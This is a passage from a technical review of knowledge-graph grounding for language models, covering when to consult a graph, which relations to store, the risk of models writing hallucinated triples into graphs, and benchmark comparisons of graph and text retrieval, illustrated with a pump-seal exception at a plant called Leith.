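Even a correct qualified triple leaves out the reason for the change at Leith. In *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations*, Han and Lai (2026) argue that fixed relation labels often discard this kind of context. In biomedicine, for example, "part of" can mean that something takes part in a process, happens during it or depends on it. They propose describing relations in ordinary language rather than adding more specific labels, because many relations are disputed, change over time or fall between categories. The pump's description might read: "The P40 at Leith has used a fluorocarbon seal since March 2026 because the liquid is hotter. Other plants still use nitrile."

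A language model can easily use that description, but a database cannot filter it by date or location. Engineers may also describe the same relation in different words. If one writes "uses a fluorocarbon seal" and another writes "runs on FKM", an abbreviation for the same rubber, a search for either phrase will miss the other. Han and Lai acknowledge that free descriptions make a graph harder to index, search and follow from node to node. They recommend keeping a small set of general labels and attaching a description to each relation.

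Their paper argues for this design but does not test it. The design suits the Leith rule well, as long as the location and start date remain qualifiers so that the query still works. The description can then include the reason for the rule, which would help an engineer decide whether another plant with hot liquid needs the same seal.

### More structure or more content

A model can use only a limited amount of text well, so a system has to balance the links that show how facts connect against the facts and wording that answer the question. Six and colleagues measured part of this trade-off. Their system ranks nodes and links by similarity to both the original question and a simpler sub-question. The retrieved graph contained the answer more often when they gave the sub-question more weight, but was better connected when they favored the original question. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate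 weighting. Retrieving more nodes and links for each sub-question brought only small gains with their larger models, because it also added irrelevant material.

SubgraphRAG does not require its triples to be connected, and its developers argue that such a requirement can exclude useful evidence. This is reasonable when the model can infer the missing connections, but it is riskier for an exception, where the link to a place or date determines whether the fact applies.

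The same choice arises when the system turns the graph into a prompt. Zhu and colleagues explain that explicit triples and paths help a model respect conditions and combine several facts, but use more tokens and can confuse a general-purpose model, especially if the graph contains errors. Ordinary prose is easier to read but can obscure how one fact leads to another.

Some systems combine the two. *GRAG* (2024) retrieves the neighbourhoods of important nodes and gives the model both a written version of them and an encoding of the graph's structure. *Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024) follows relations in a graph but uses related documents to decide which entities to keep. *LinearRAG* (2025) links entities to the sentences and passages that mention them, without extracting relations, and retrieves the passages so that the model reads the original wording. For the Leith seal, a graph might need to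 store only that the P40 at Leith is Unit 3. A system could follow that link to the log entry, which gives the new material, the date and the reason.

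## Choosing when to consult the graph and which relations to put in it

A graph can correct the Leith answer only if someone has entered the rule and the system looks it up when an engineer asks. "Selective grounding" covers both the builders' decision about which relations to store and the system's decision, for each question, about whether to consult the graph. Researchers have tested lookup decisions much more thoroughly than storage decisions. In this section, hallucination means a plausible statement that is false about the world.

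### A popularity threshold for each relation

Deciding question by question whether to search goes back to *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Its method, Adaptive Retrieval, sets a threshold of Wikipedia page views for each type of relation. The system searches if the question's subject falls below the threshold, and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. The researchers chose the thresholds that produced the most correct answers on a separate group of questions. Setting a threshold for each relation accounts for those such as "country", which a model can often guess even for an obscure subject.

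According to the paper's introduction, the method improved results on PopQA by up to 10%. The best system, built on GPT-3 davinci-003, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any system that treated all questions alike. The method also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. With BM25, davinci-003 used retrieval for only 40% of the questions. The saving fell to 15% on EntityQuestions, which has few famous subjects. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they could answer so few questions on their own that the best thresholds triggered retrieval almost every time.

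These systems retrieved text, but a system using a graph must also decide when to retrieve. Popularity is a rough guide. A popularity threshold for "education" applies to every politician, so it cannot single out George H. W. Bush, who is famous but whose education people rarely mention. Harrow's P40 would have no page views from which to measure its popularity.

### The break-even rule

A lookup is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than it costs. Let s be the chance that the lookup fetches the right evidence, u the model's accuracy with that evidence, and m its accuracy when the lookup fetches something else. Accuracy with a lookup is then

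r = s·u + (1 − s)·m

The system should consult the graph when r − a > c, where a is the model's closed-book accuracy and c is the cost of a lookup in the same units as accuracy. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) gives a more general rule, in which a system retrieves when the expected gain in answer quality exceeds the retrieval cost multiplied by the value placed on resources.

Here are two invented cases with s = 0.85 and u = 0.97.

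| Question | Accuracy without lookup (a) | Accuracy after a failed lookup (m) | Accuracy with lookup (r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | Skip |
| Rare fact | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Consult |

The lookup is equally reliable in both cases, but the model has far more correct answers to lose on the common fact. Solving the inequality for s shows how reliable a lookup has to be:

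s > (a + c − m)/(u − m)

If a lookup adds no overhead, it must succeed more than 95% of the time to be worthwhile for the common fact, but 12% is enough for the rare fact.

In the PopQA results for davinci-003, s = 0.42, u = 0.84 and m = 0.10, which gives r = 0.41, compared with a closed-book accuracy of 0.34. The search had to succeed about 32% of the time to match closed-book accuracy. It succeeded 42% of the time, so searching for every question raised overall accuracy.

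A system can also handle failed lookups better. A graph lookup can find no matching triple, whereas a text search nearly always returns something. If the model then answers as it would have without the lookup, m equals a, and consulting the graph cannot lower accuracy as long as u is higher than a. In the table, r for the common fact would rise from 0.91 to 0.97, so the only reason to skip the lookup would be the resources it uses. This does not help when the graph returns a triple that matches but does not apply, such as the one that gives nitrile as the P40's seal material.

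### Estimating what the model knows

Applying the rule requires the model's accuracy on the question at hand, which a system can only estimate. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight published systems and 27 standard measures of a model's uncertainty, all using Llama 3.1 8B and BM25 on six sets of 500 questions. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) used the same set-up to test routers based only on the question, trained on features such as page views or the number of triples about each entity.

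The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the correct answer. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require several facts.

| Method | Basis for the decision | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | None | 63.6 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 1 |
| Always search once | None | 61.0 | 49.6 | 37.4 | 1 |
| Popularity | Page views of the entities | 63.2 | 49.8 | 35.6 | 1 |
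| Maximum entropy | Uncertainty about the least certain token | 65.0 | 50.6 | 37.6 | 1.2–2.0 |
| SeaKR | The model's internal states | 65.6 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 12.3–14.6 |
| AdaptiveRAG | A trained classifier | 62.8 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 1.5–5.2 |
| Perfect choice | Whether the closed-book answer is wrong | 73.6 | 60.8 | 50.0 | 1.4–1.7 |

Searching every time lowered accuracy on TriviaQA and raised it on the other two sets. The maximum-entropy method did slightly better than both fixed policies on all three sets, and on TriviaQA it searched for only 22% of the questions. But with 500 questions per set, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The method scored about nine to twelve points below a perfect choice of when to search, which is a much larger gap.

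AdaptiveRAG's gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which looks like an exception, probably comes from extra searches rather than from choosing well when to search. Its classifier can choose to search several times, and a system that searched repeatedly for every question, without a classifier, scored the same 45.4%.

A system can also be good at recognising what a model knows without answering well, or the reverse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SeaKR was good at identifying which simple questions the model could answer, yet on Natural Questions it scored lower than the model did without searching. DRAGIN, which monitors the probabilities of individual tokens, had the best score on TriviaQA (66.6%) but was poor at identifying what the model knew.

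The popularity router mostly reproduced the better of the two fixed policies. It used search for 92% of the questions in Natural Questions and 15% of those in TriviaQA, so it had learned more about which collection benefits from search than about which individual questions do. Its advantage is that it needs no extra model calls. Marina and colleagues also tried scoring the model's confidence about each Wikidata entity in advance, so that a router could look up the score when a question arrives. A plant could do the same for the pumps in its own graph, although a score for a whole entity would again miss a single relation that the model knows poorly.

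### Asking current models how sure they are

Developers of commercial models often hide token probabilities and internal states, which rules out most of these methods. Sah and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If confidence fell below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked again. They tested each model on 3,000 questions in July 2026 and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

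| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |
| Better of the first two, chosen afterwards | 0.523 | 4.0 | 1,055 |

The confidence rule scored highest of the three policies a developer could use. It fetched 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28% more tokens because of the extra question about confidence. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, it was significantly better than always retrieving in two and significantly worse in one.

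Part of that lead may not come from selection. GPT-5.5 answered from memory only when its stated confidence was 1.0, the threshold, and it retrieved for 98.5% of the questions. Its F1 was still about 0.016 higher than with constant retrieval, the same as the average lead across the three models. The differences between the prompts or random variation between runs could explain this. Sah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their comparison against random selection, because that control omitted the question about confidence.

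Gemini's results on TriviaQA are better evidence for selective retrieval. Retrieving for every question lowered its F1 from 0.756 to 0.742, while the confidence rule raised it to 0.765 and retrieved for only 19% of the questions.

Stated confidence was far too high to use directly as the value of *a* in the break-even rule. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 0.85, although only 36% of its answers matched the key exactly. Exact matching is strict, but the gap is still large. Stated confidence was more useful for ranking questions. When a question that retrieval helped was paired with one that it didn't, the models were more uncertain about the first roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The threshold also has to suit the model, since a value of 1.0 made GPT-5.5 retrieve almost always and Gemini 63% of the time.

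### Training a model to look facts up

Another design builds lookup into text generation. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to output a special token whenever they are about to state a fact of a type that the graph covers. The token names the relation, and the model adds the subject. A program then pauses the model, finds the object in the graph and inserts it into the text. Because the model consults the graph for every such fact, this design doesn't require an estimate of which facts the model can recall correctly.

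In a tenth of the training lookups, the researchers replaced the result with a signal that the lookup had failed, so that the model would learn to fall back on memory. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On passages about entities from YAGO, a general knowledge graph, perplexity averaged 5.89 with the graph and 7.03 for models fine-tuned on the same material without lookups. When every lookup failed, it rose to 7.40, partly because the measure also penalizes the useless queries the model writes. A model trained to rely on a graph may therefore do worse than an ordinary one when the graph has nothing relevant.

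Two related designs start earlier, in pretraining. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) leaves the retrieved values out of the training loss, so training does little to make the model memorise them, and the model learns to write a query instead. *Co-LMLM* (2026) removes the fixed list of relations and teaches the model when and how to retrieve while it learns to predict text.

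None of this solves the problem at Leith, because a query in the format of Crespin and colleagues contains a subject and a relation but no qualifier. If several objects match, the program picks one at random, so a query for the P40's seal material would return nitrile or fluorocarbon regardless of the plant.

### Why the rule misses an overshadowed exception

Suppose the P40 were a well-known pump and a model answered 95% of questions about it correctly. An engineer asks about the seal at Leith, which is an exception. The familiar association between the P40 and nitrile suppresses that exception, and the model answers "nitrile" with full confidence.

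| | a | m | r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the router estimates | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.91 | Skip |
| The truth for this question | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 | Consult |

The rule's arithmetic is correct, but the router supplied the wrong value of a. The pump's popularity and the model's high stated confidence both suggest a reliable answer. Sampling several answers would not help, because the model would give nitrile each time.

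Tuning the router on more questions is unlikely to reveal the error. If one P40 question in a hundred concerns Leith, getting all of those wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. A threshold that maximises overall accuracy will therefore leave the error in place, even though the engineer at Leith gets a wrong answer every time.

A better trigger for exceptions would be a list of every pair of entity and relation that has a qualified statement in the graph, such as the P40 and its seal material. The system could consult the graph whenever a question involves a listed pair, however confident the model is. Checking the list needs no extra model call once the system has identified the entity and relation. A question about the same pair from an engineer at another plant would also trigger a lookup, but this does little harm if the query handles locations correctly. The list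 covers only exceptions that someone has recorded, so its value depends on what goes into the graph.

### Filling sparse regions of the graph

One way to choose additions is to look for places where the graph has few links. Askin, Hadar and Conway-Smith (2026), in *Enhancing Metacognitive AI*, automated this in a system called MetaKGEnrich. For each user question, it takes these steps:

1. Build a small graph from one web search result.
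2. Score every node on seven measures of how well connected it is, and call a node sparse if its score is at or below the median.
3. Have GPT-4o write five factual questions for each measure, aimed at the sparse nodes.
4. Search the web for each question and add the top result to the graph.
5. Answer the user's question again, and have GPT-4 judge whether the answer has improved.

One of the measures finds isolated nodes, which have no links. Another, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node, which helps find where a connecting fact is missing. On 30 questions from each of three collections, GPT-4 judged that 80% to 87% of the answers improved. Questions about isolated nodes helped most (84% to 92%), and those meant to complete groups of already connected nodes helped least (71% to 78%).

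These figures do not show that looking for sparse regions is a good way to choose. The starting graph came from a single search result, so almost any further reading on the subject might have improved the answer. The researchers did not test this by comparing against the same number of results for randomly chosen nodes. An answer could also count as improved because it added detail. For example, the system already had the fact that the first African-American air force unit trained at Tuskegee, Alabama, and the improved answer added the unit's name and the airfield.

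The method also has no natural stopping point, because at least half the nodes are always at or below the median. More importantly, the model may already answer accurately about a sparse region of the graph. A dense region can also lack the relation that matters. For example, the P40 might have dozens of links to parts, dealers and plants but still be missing the Leith exception.

### Adding what the question needs

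*Enrich-on-Graph* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the question to choose which relations to put in the graph. One of its examples asks for the currency of the place where Astrid Fischel Volio held office. Freebase contains the answer, but the path from her to the colón passes through an unnamed node, the post of First Vice President of Costa Rica, and then Costa Rica.

Their system first has a language model break the question into simpler ones and rewrite each triple as a question, so that it is easy to compare with them. The system keeps the 300 most relevant triples. The model then adds structural triples, which reverse a link or replace a long path with a direct link, such as one from Fischel Volio to Costa Rica. It also adds triples that give an entity's type, such as that Fischel Volio is a politician. Finally, the model answers from the enlarged graph.

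With GPT-4o mini, enrichment raised the share of questions with a correct top answer from 58.8% to 70.8% on ComplexWebQuestions, and from 81.4% to 85.0% on the easier WebQSP. The system made four model calls per question and, on ComplexWebQuestions, cost about half as much as Think-on-Graph. Structural additions alone raised the ComplexWebQuestions score to 70.2%. These additions mostly restate what the graph already implies, so much of the benefit seems to come from making stored facts easier to use rather than adding knowledge.

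Li and colleagues also checked the additions for 100 WebQSP questions. In eight cases, the model had enriched triples unrelated to the question. It added a wrong or irrelevant link in one case and a wrong or irrelevant category in two. These counts are low, but they combine false additions with irrelevant ones, so they do not show how often the model added false information. A separate check of the final answers to 100 questions found 11 hallucinations, compared with 23 when the model answered without the graph.

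Direct links are risky when a fact depends on a condition. If approval A17 connects the P40 to fluorocarbon and also to Leith, replacing the path through A17 with a direct link produces (P40, seal material, fluorocarbon), which is false for every other plant. Because the additions come from the model's memory, this method also cannot supply the name Ostrell Seals or the entry in the Leith log.

Other systems use the question to identify missing information but get it from outside. *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (2025) has a model explain why the current graph cannot solve a task, then call tools to obtain what is missing. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) asks the model to write a separate question for each missing piece of information, and its prompt mentions conditions. Such a prompt could lead a system to ask whether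 the P40's seal depends on the site. A sparsity measure or confidence score would not suggest that question.

### Storing what the model gets wrong

The most direct approach would be to test the model and store the relations it misses. A builder would take triples from trusted sources, such as parts catalogues and maintenance logs, and turn each one into closed-book questions, with and without any condition attached to it. Triples the model reliably gets right could stay out of the graph, and the rest would go in.

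How often people ask about a fact also matters. A stored triple prevents roughly n(r − a) wrong answers a year, where n is the number of questions about it each year. If engineers ask about the Leith seal 50 times a year, the figures above imply about 39 fewer errors. They might ask about the corrosion of carbon steel in seawater more often, but storing that fact doesn't help if the model already answers those questions correctly. A plant's staff may also need a fact every week even if it is very rare on the web.

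A short literature search found no study that directly tested this procedure by comparing a graph built from one model's errors with a full graph or a random selection of the same size. In the closest work, *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) repaired the model instead. They built graphs about diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties slowly, and trained Qwen3-14B on questions made from them. They then tested the model on single triples. A language model examined each failure, and the system either generated more training questions about that fact or removed the triple as unreliable.

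After this repair, the model answered every question in the cleaned test set correctly. That score does not measure how well the method works on new facts, because the researchers trained the model on its failures and removed bad triples from the test. A more useful result is that reinforcement learning on simpler questions produced larger and more consistent gains on harder questions, which require three to five linked facts, when it started from a repaired model. The audit is also worth copying, because when a model's answer conflicts with a triple, the triple itself may be wrong. A builder who stored every apparent miss would also store the graph's errors.

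Testing every triple in a large graph would take a lot of computation. *CLADE* (2026) suggests a quicker first filter, which is to check whether the article about one entity names the other. It tested small Qwen2.5 models on 1,800 links between drugs and diseases from PrimeKG, a biomedical graph. When a drug's Wikipedia article did not name the disease, the 0.5-billion-parameter model picked the right one out of five 25.1% of the time. Chance is 20%, so after correcting for guessing, the model recalled only about 6% of these facts ((0.251 − 0.20)/0.80 ≈ 0.06). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the odds of a correct answer were 3.7 times higher when the article named the exact disease than when it named only the disease's family. Naming only the family was no better than leaving the disease out.

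A builder could therefore start with facts that widely read sources omit or state only in general terms. The Leith exception is a good example, because public sources give at most the seal that the P40 usually takes. Larger models probably get more of the omitted facts right, so the builder would need to test this way of choosing facts on a sample before relying on it.

### When a model writes its own errors into the graph

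The main danger of letting a model add to a graph is that it may store its hallucinations there. A wrong triple can do more harm than a wrong answer in a conversation, which affects one user, because the model can retrieve the triple as evidence for many later questions and will then appear to have a source.

The risk remains even when the model has good documents to work from. *GraphMERT* compared two graphs built from research papers on diabetes. The graph written by Qwen3-32B scored 40.2% for factual accuracy, while one from a specialised model with only 80 million parameters, which lets readers trace each triple to a source text, scored 69.8%. Removing doubtful triples raised the scores to 55.6% and 76.9%, but many triples still failed the test even in the better graph.

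One safeguard is to verify each triple before storing it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) describes a graph for which a DeepSeek model proposed triples and a program discarded any that it could not confirm in Wikidata. This left 432,562 relations among about 100,000 entities. The method is safe, but it cannot extend a graph beyond Wikidata because it rejects any fact that Wikidata lacks. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) instead builds a graph from the model's memory, then corrects and expands it with retrieved text. Asking a second model to confirm a triple is weaker protection because both models can be wrong. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), which lets users compare different models' statements about an entity, shows a GPT model and a Llama model both giving a wrong birth date for the computer scientist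 Ilya Sutskever.

Another response is to label the source. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), an agent that finds nothing in the graph adds the missing facts, and the system tags them as generated by a language model. The tag lets an auditor find and delete these facts, but it doesn't verify them. It would be safer not to use them as evidence for an answer until someone has found a document that supports them. For a seal that holds back hot liquid, that document should be the plant's log or the manufacturer's data.

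### When the model changes

A graph fitted to one model's gaps will not fit the next model's. In Google's scores on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 45.5% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro missed 27.9%. If a builder had stored a fact for every question the older model missed, at least 39% of those facts would have been unnecessary for the newer one.

Unneeded entries do little harm as long as they are true, because they take up little space and the router can skip them. Missing entries are a more serious problem, because a new model may fail on something the old one got right, and the graph would have no entry for it. Models differ in the facts they output. In *GPTKB v1.5*, the GPT model produced 40 triples about Sutskever and the Llama model produced 14, although a model that lists fewer facts has not necessarily learned fewer.

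The builder can therefore keep the test questions and their sources, including those for facts left out of the graph, and rerun the test whenever the model changes. The builder also needs to reset the lookup threshold at that point. Private facts need less attention, since no model will learn the Leith log unless someone includes it in the training data, so they are the best entries to start with.

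### Common facts that connect rare ones

Leaving out every relation the model already gets right can also break paths through the graph. Suppose Ostrell Seals is in Turin and an engineer asks which country the P40's seal comes from. The graph has the rare links from the seal to Ostrell and from Ostrell to Turin, but the builder has omitted the link from Turin to Italy because every model gets it right. A database query that needs all three links returns nothing.

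In an example from Li and colleagues, ChatGPT had to name the currency of the place whose religious leadership is the Society of Jesus. The retrieved triples led to Argentina but did not include its currency. They did include Italy's currency and a false claim that Pope Francis was born in Italy, so ChatGPT answered "euro". After enrichment added more triples, including one linking Argentina to the peso, the model answered correctly.

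*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) measured the effect of missing links on WebQSP. Three simplified versions of its system answered about 78% of the questions correctly with the complete graph and 66–71% with the sparsest one. The full system tries to predict missing links, and it was less accurate without this feature.

A language model can often supply a common link from memory, as Think-on-Graph did when its graph lacked a relation for Australia's majority party. This works only if retrieval gets as far as the gap and the model identifies the missing relation. It is more reliable to take common facts from a public graph such as Wikidata and connect the plant's own entries to it. The builder then has to select and maintain only the private part. Measures such as betweenness could help show where one more common fact would connect two groups of rare ones.

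Exceptions need the usual case stored beside them for a different reason. Suppose the graph stored only the Leith rule because the model can already state that the seal is usually nitrile. An engineer at a second plant who asked about the P40 would get only one triple about its seal, naming fluorocarbon. A model that failed to account for the location would then wrongly apply the exception to the second plant. The builder should therefore store both statements, even though the model can produce one of them unaided.

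## Tests of graph grounding: gains and failures

Researchers usually test graph grounding by asking a model the same questions with different evidence, such as no evidence, passages of text, or triples from a graph. Comparing triples with passages is the most useful test, because almost any relevant evidence helps a model that lacks a fact. In this section, hallucination means a statement that is false about the world. Researchers estimate whether a statement is false by looking for support in Wikipedia or a web search. Most of the models tested are now old, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

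### Long answers with and without a graph

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces OKGQA, a test with 850 open-ended questions, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974. Each question calls for a paragraph, which gives the model many chances to make something up. The researchers took the entities named in each question and collected every triple within two links of them in DBpedia, a public graph derived from Wikipedia. They cut the resulting graph from about 7,200 nodes to 48 on average, then gave the model single triples, paths or a connected subgraph from it.

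Two automatic checkers split each answer into claims. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, and SAFE checks it using Google searches. The table gives the percentage of supported claims.

| Evidence | GPT-4o, FActScore | GPT-4o, SAFE | GPT-4o mini, FActScore | Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.5 | 50.2 | 45.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5 | 87.4 | 65.7 | not tested |
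| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 | 67.7 | 62.4 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 70.1 | 65.4 |

Giving GPT-4o a subgraph cut its unsupported claims by nearly half according to both checkers, although they gave different hallucination rates. Its comprehensiveness score also rose, from 65.4% to 76.6%, so the improvement did not come from writing less. Asking the model to reason step by step without evidence lowered its FActScore slightly, to 54.3%.

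Much of the benefit came from having evidence of any kind. Wikipedia passages raised GPT-4o's FActScore by 14 points and paths from the graph raised it by 20, so using the graph instead of passages added about six points. FActScore also favours both kinds of evidence, since a claim copied from Wikipedia or DBpedia will usually pass a check against Wikipedia. SAFE is less prone to this problem, and on it the graph beat passages by only about three points.

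OKGQA does not test rare facts, as its example questions are about famous people like Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. It also does not test entity linking, because the researchers started from the right entities.

### How much corruption the benefit survives

Sui and colleagues then damaged the graph in four ways: deleting links, attaching links to the wrong entity, swapping the relations of two links, or replacing a relation with a wrong one. With triples or paths as evidence, the benefit disappeared once they had damaged about half the links. Replacing relations did more harm, ending the benefit at about 40%. Subgraphs held up better than triples or paths at every level of damage.

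These limits are generous because the damaged graph was compared with GPT-4o reasoning without evidence. Text passages scored 15 points higher than that baseline, and the undamaged graph beat passages by only three to six points. Much less damage would therefore erase the graph's advantage over text.

The damage was also random, while real errors often follow a pattern. An extraction program that dropped every qualifier would alter only about a fifth of a graph like Wikidata, well under the 40% limit, but it would make the Leith rule false. A few bad triples may not spoil a long answer about Einstein, because it draws on many others, but the answer about the Leith seal depends on one triple.

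### Rare facts

In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kumar, Kim and colleagues made an early attempt to combine graphs and passages for rare facts. They measured an entity's rarity by the number of Wikidata triples that have it as their subject. One set of 27,691 questions covered entities with 15 to 100 triples, and another set of the same size covered entities with fewer than three. Both sets had the same mix of relations, so that neither would be harder just because it asked about relations whose answers are harder to guess.

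Without retrieved text, GPT-3 correctly answered 26.5% of the first set and 22.1% of the rarer set. Adding the top passage from a dense retriever lowered these scores to 14.3% and 18.2%. On PopQA, a retrieved paragraph had helped most with obscure subjects, but retrieval was much less accurate here. For the rarest entities, the top passage contained the answer only 23% of the time, below the roughly 32% above which retrieval helped GPT-3 on PopQA.

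Kumar and colleagues then used Wikidata to re-rank the passages, and accuracy on the rarer set rose to 30.95%. This is poor evidence that graphs help, because the re-ranking relied on the correct answer, which a real system would not know. The program preferred passages that resembled the names along a Wikidata path from the question's subject to that answer. The researchers had removed the triples behind the questions, but the path still ended at the answer. They also did not give GPT-3 any triples.

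The study's grading was also strict. Kumar and colleagues read 100 answers from the rarer set that had been marked wrong, and only 45 were simply wrong. Another 19 were too general or too specific, such as "South Korea" where the answer key had "Seoul", and 12 were responses to badly generated questions.

*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* is a more realistic test. Its system builds a small graph for each question while answering:

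1. The model turns the question into a few starting triples.
2. It adds related triples from memory, up to three links out.
3. It picks a triple that looks wrong or incomplete, searches Wikipedia and Google, and corrects or extends the graph. It can do this up to five times.
4. It answers using only the triples in the finished graph.

For example, one question is which play inspired the dances that the pianist Dag Achatz transcribed. The model links the dances to *West Side Story* from memory, and a search links *West Side Story* to *Romeo and Juliet*.

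On SimpleQA, Llama 4 Scout scored 11.7% when it reasoned from memory in ordinary prose and 14.1% when it wrote its memories as graph triples, a small gain. It scored 16.6% with retrieved text and 37.1% with the full system. The graph may not account for all of that 20-point gap, because the text baseline could search only Wikipedia, while the full system also used Google. Many of SimpleQA's answers are probably missing from the Wikipedia pages that a simple search returns. Giving the text baseline the same Google results would show how much of the gap comes from the graph.

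### Single facts and joined facts

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of graph and text retrieval. GPT-4o mini extracted the graphs from the documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and the researchers kept other settings the same where they could. The test sets included Natural Questions, where most questions need a single fact, and HotpotQA, where the model must combine several. Another, MultiHop-RAG, also has questions about timing and questions that can't be answered from the documents, for which the correct response is that the information is missing.

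The graph methods differ in what they give the model. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups related entities and summarises each group. Its local search returns details about the entities in the question along with low-level summaries, and its global search returns only high-level summaries. HippoRAG2 uses a graph to choose passages but gives the model their original text.

| Method | Natural Questions, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | Timing questions, accuracy | Unanswerable questions, accuracy |
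|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 18.7 | 98.7 |
| Triples with source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 17.2 | 97.3 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 19.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 49.9 | 85.7 |

Passages did best on questions about single facts. The better graph methods led by two or three points on questions that required joining facts, and by about 20 points on questions about timing. Triples alone did very badly, but only about 65% of the correct answers appeared anywhere in the extracted graphs, so the poor result reflects gaps in the extraction more than a weakness of the triple format. A carefully curated graph might do much better.

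The methods that did well on questions about timing were also more likely to answer questions that had no answer in the documents. GraphRAG's global search handled only 19.3% of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 96.0% for passages. In a separate run with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, extracting the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini raised accuracy on timing from 49.1% to 58.5% but lowered it on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 81.1%. This fits the earlier finding by Joren and colleagues that models abstain less when the prompt contains material that looks relevant.

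Graph and passage retrieval each answered questions that the other missed. On MultiHop-RAG, the model answered 13.6% of questions correctly only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with passages. Han and colleagues had a model send each question to one method or the other, depending on whether it asked for a fact or for reasoning. With the 70B model, this improved on the better single method by just 1.1%, while giving the model both kinds of evidence improved on it by 6.4%. Choosing the right method for each question is hard, as it was for systems that decide whether to search at all.

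Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, found a similar trade-off between two ways of searching the same kind of graph. They extended Baek and colleagues' method by splitting each question into simpler ones. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, this helped with questions that need several links, but the extended method did slightly worse than other graph methods on questions that need only one.

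A newer study, *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026), suggests where the benefit comes from. It separated questions for which the model had all the necessary evidence from those for which some was missing. It tested two graph versions, labelled "+KG" and "+KGret", and pooled the results of four models.

| Questions and evidence | No graph | +KG | +KGret |
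|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, complete | 97.7% | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| HotpotQA, incomplete | 34.6% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| Across scientific papers, complete | 84.7% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Across scientific papers, incomplete | 58.4% | 64.0% | 77.6% |

When the evidence was complete, adding a graph raised scores by at most four points and in one case lowered them by six. Graphs helped more when part of the evidence was missing, although on HotpotQA complete evidence improved scores much more than either graph did. On a third set, based on document pages, every model failed every question with incomplete evidence, with or without a graph. If each version's own search determined which questions had incomplete evidence, the groups differ slightly between columns, so small differences in score between columns mean little.

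### A test on cancer guidelines

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared text retrieval with seven graph systems on a collection of old novels and a collection of US cancer treatment guidelines. The guidelines are closer to the problem at Leith, because the right treatment often depends on a condition such as the stage of the disease. GPT-4o mini answered the questions. The accuracy score combines similarity in meaning to the reference answer with factual agreement.

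| Method | Novels, single facts | Novels, joined facts | Guidelines, single facts | Guidelines, joined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, re-ranked | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |

On joined-fact questions, HippoRAG2 scored about ten points higher than text search for the novels but only three points higher for the medical guidelines. This is probably because text search already found 86% of the evidence needed for these questions in the guidelines, compared with 64% in the novels. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored much lower than text search on both kinds of medical question, so the choice of graph method mattered more than the choice between graphs and text.

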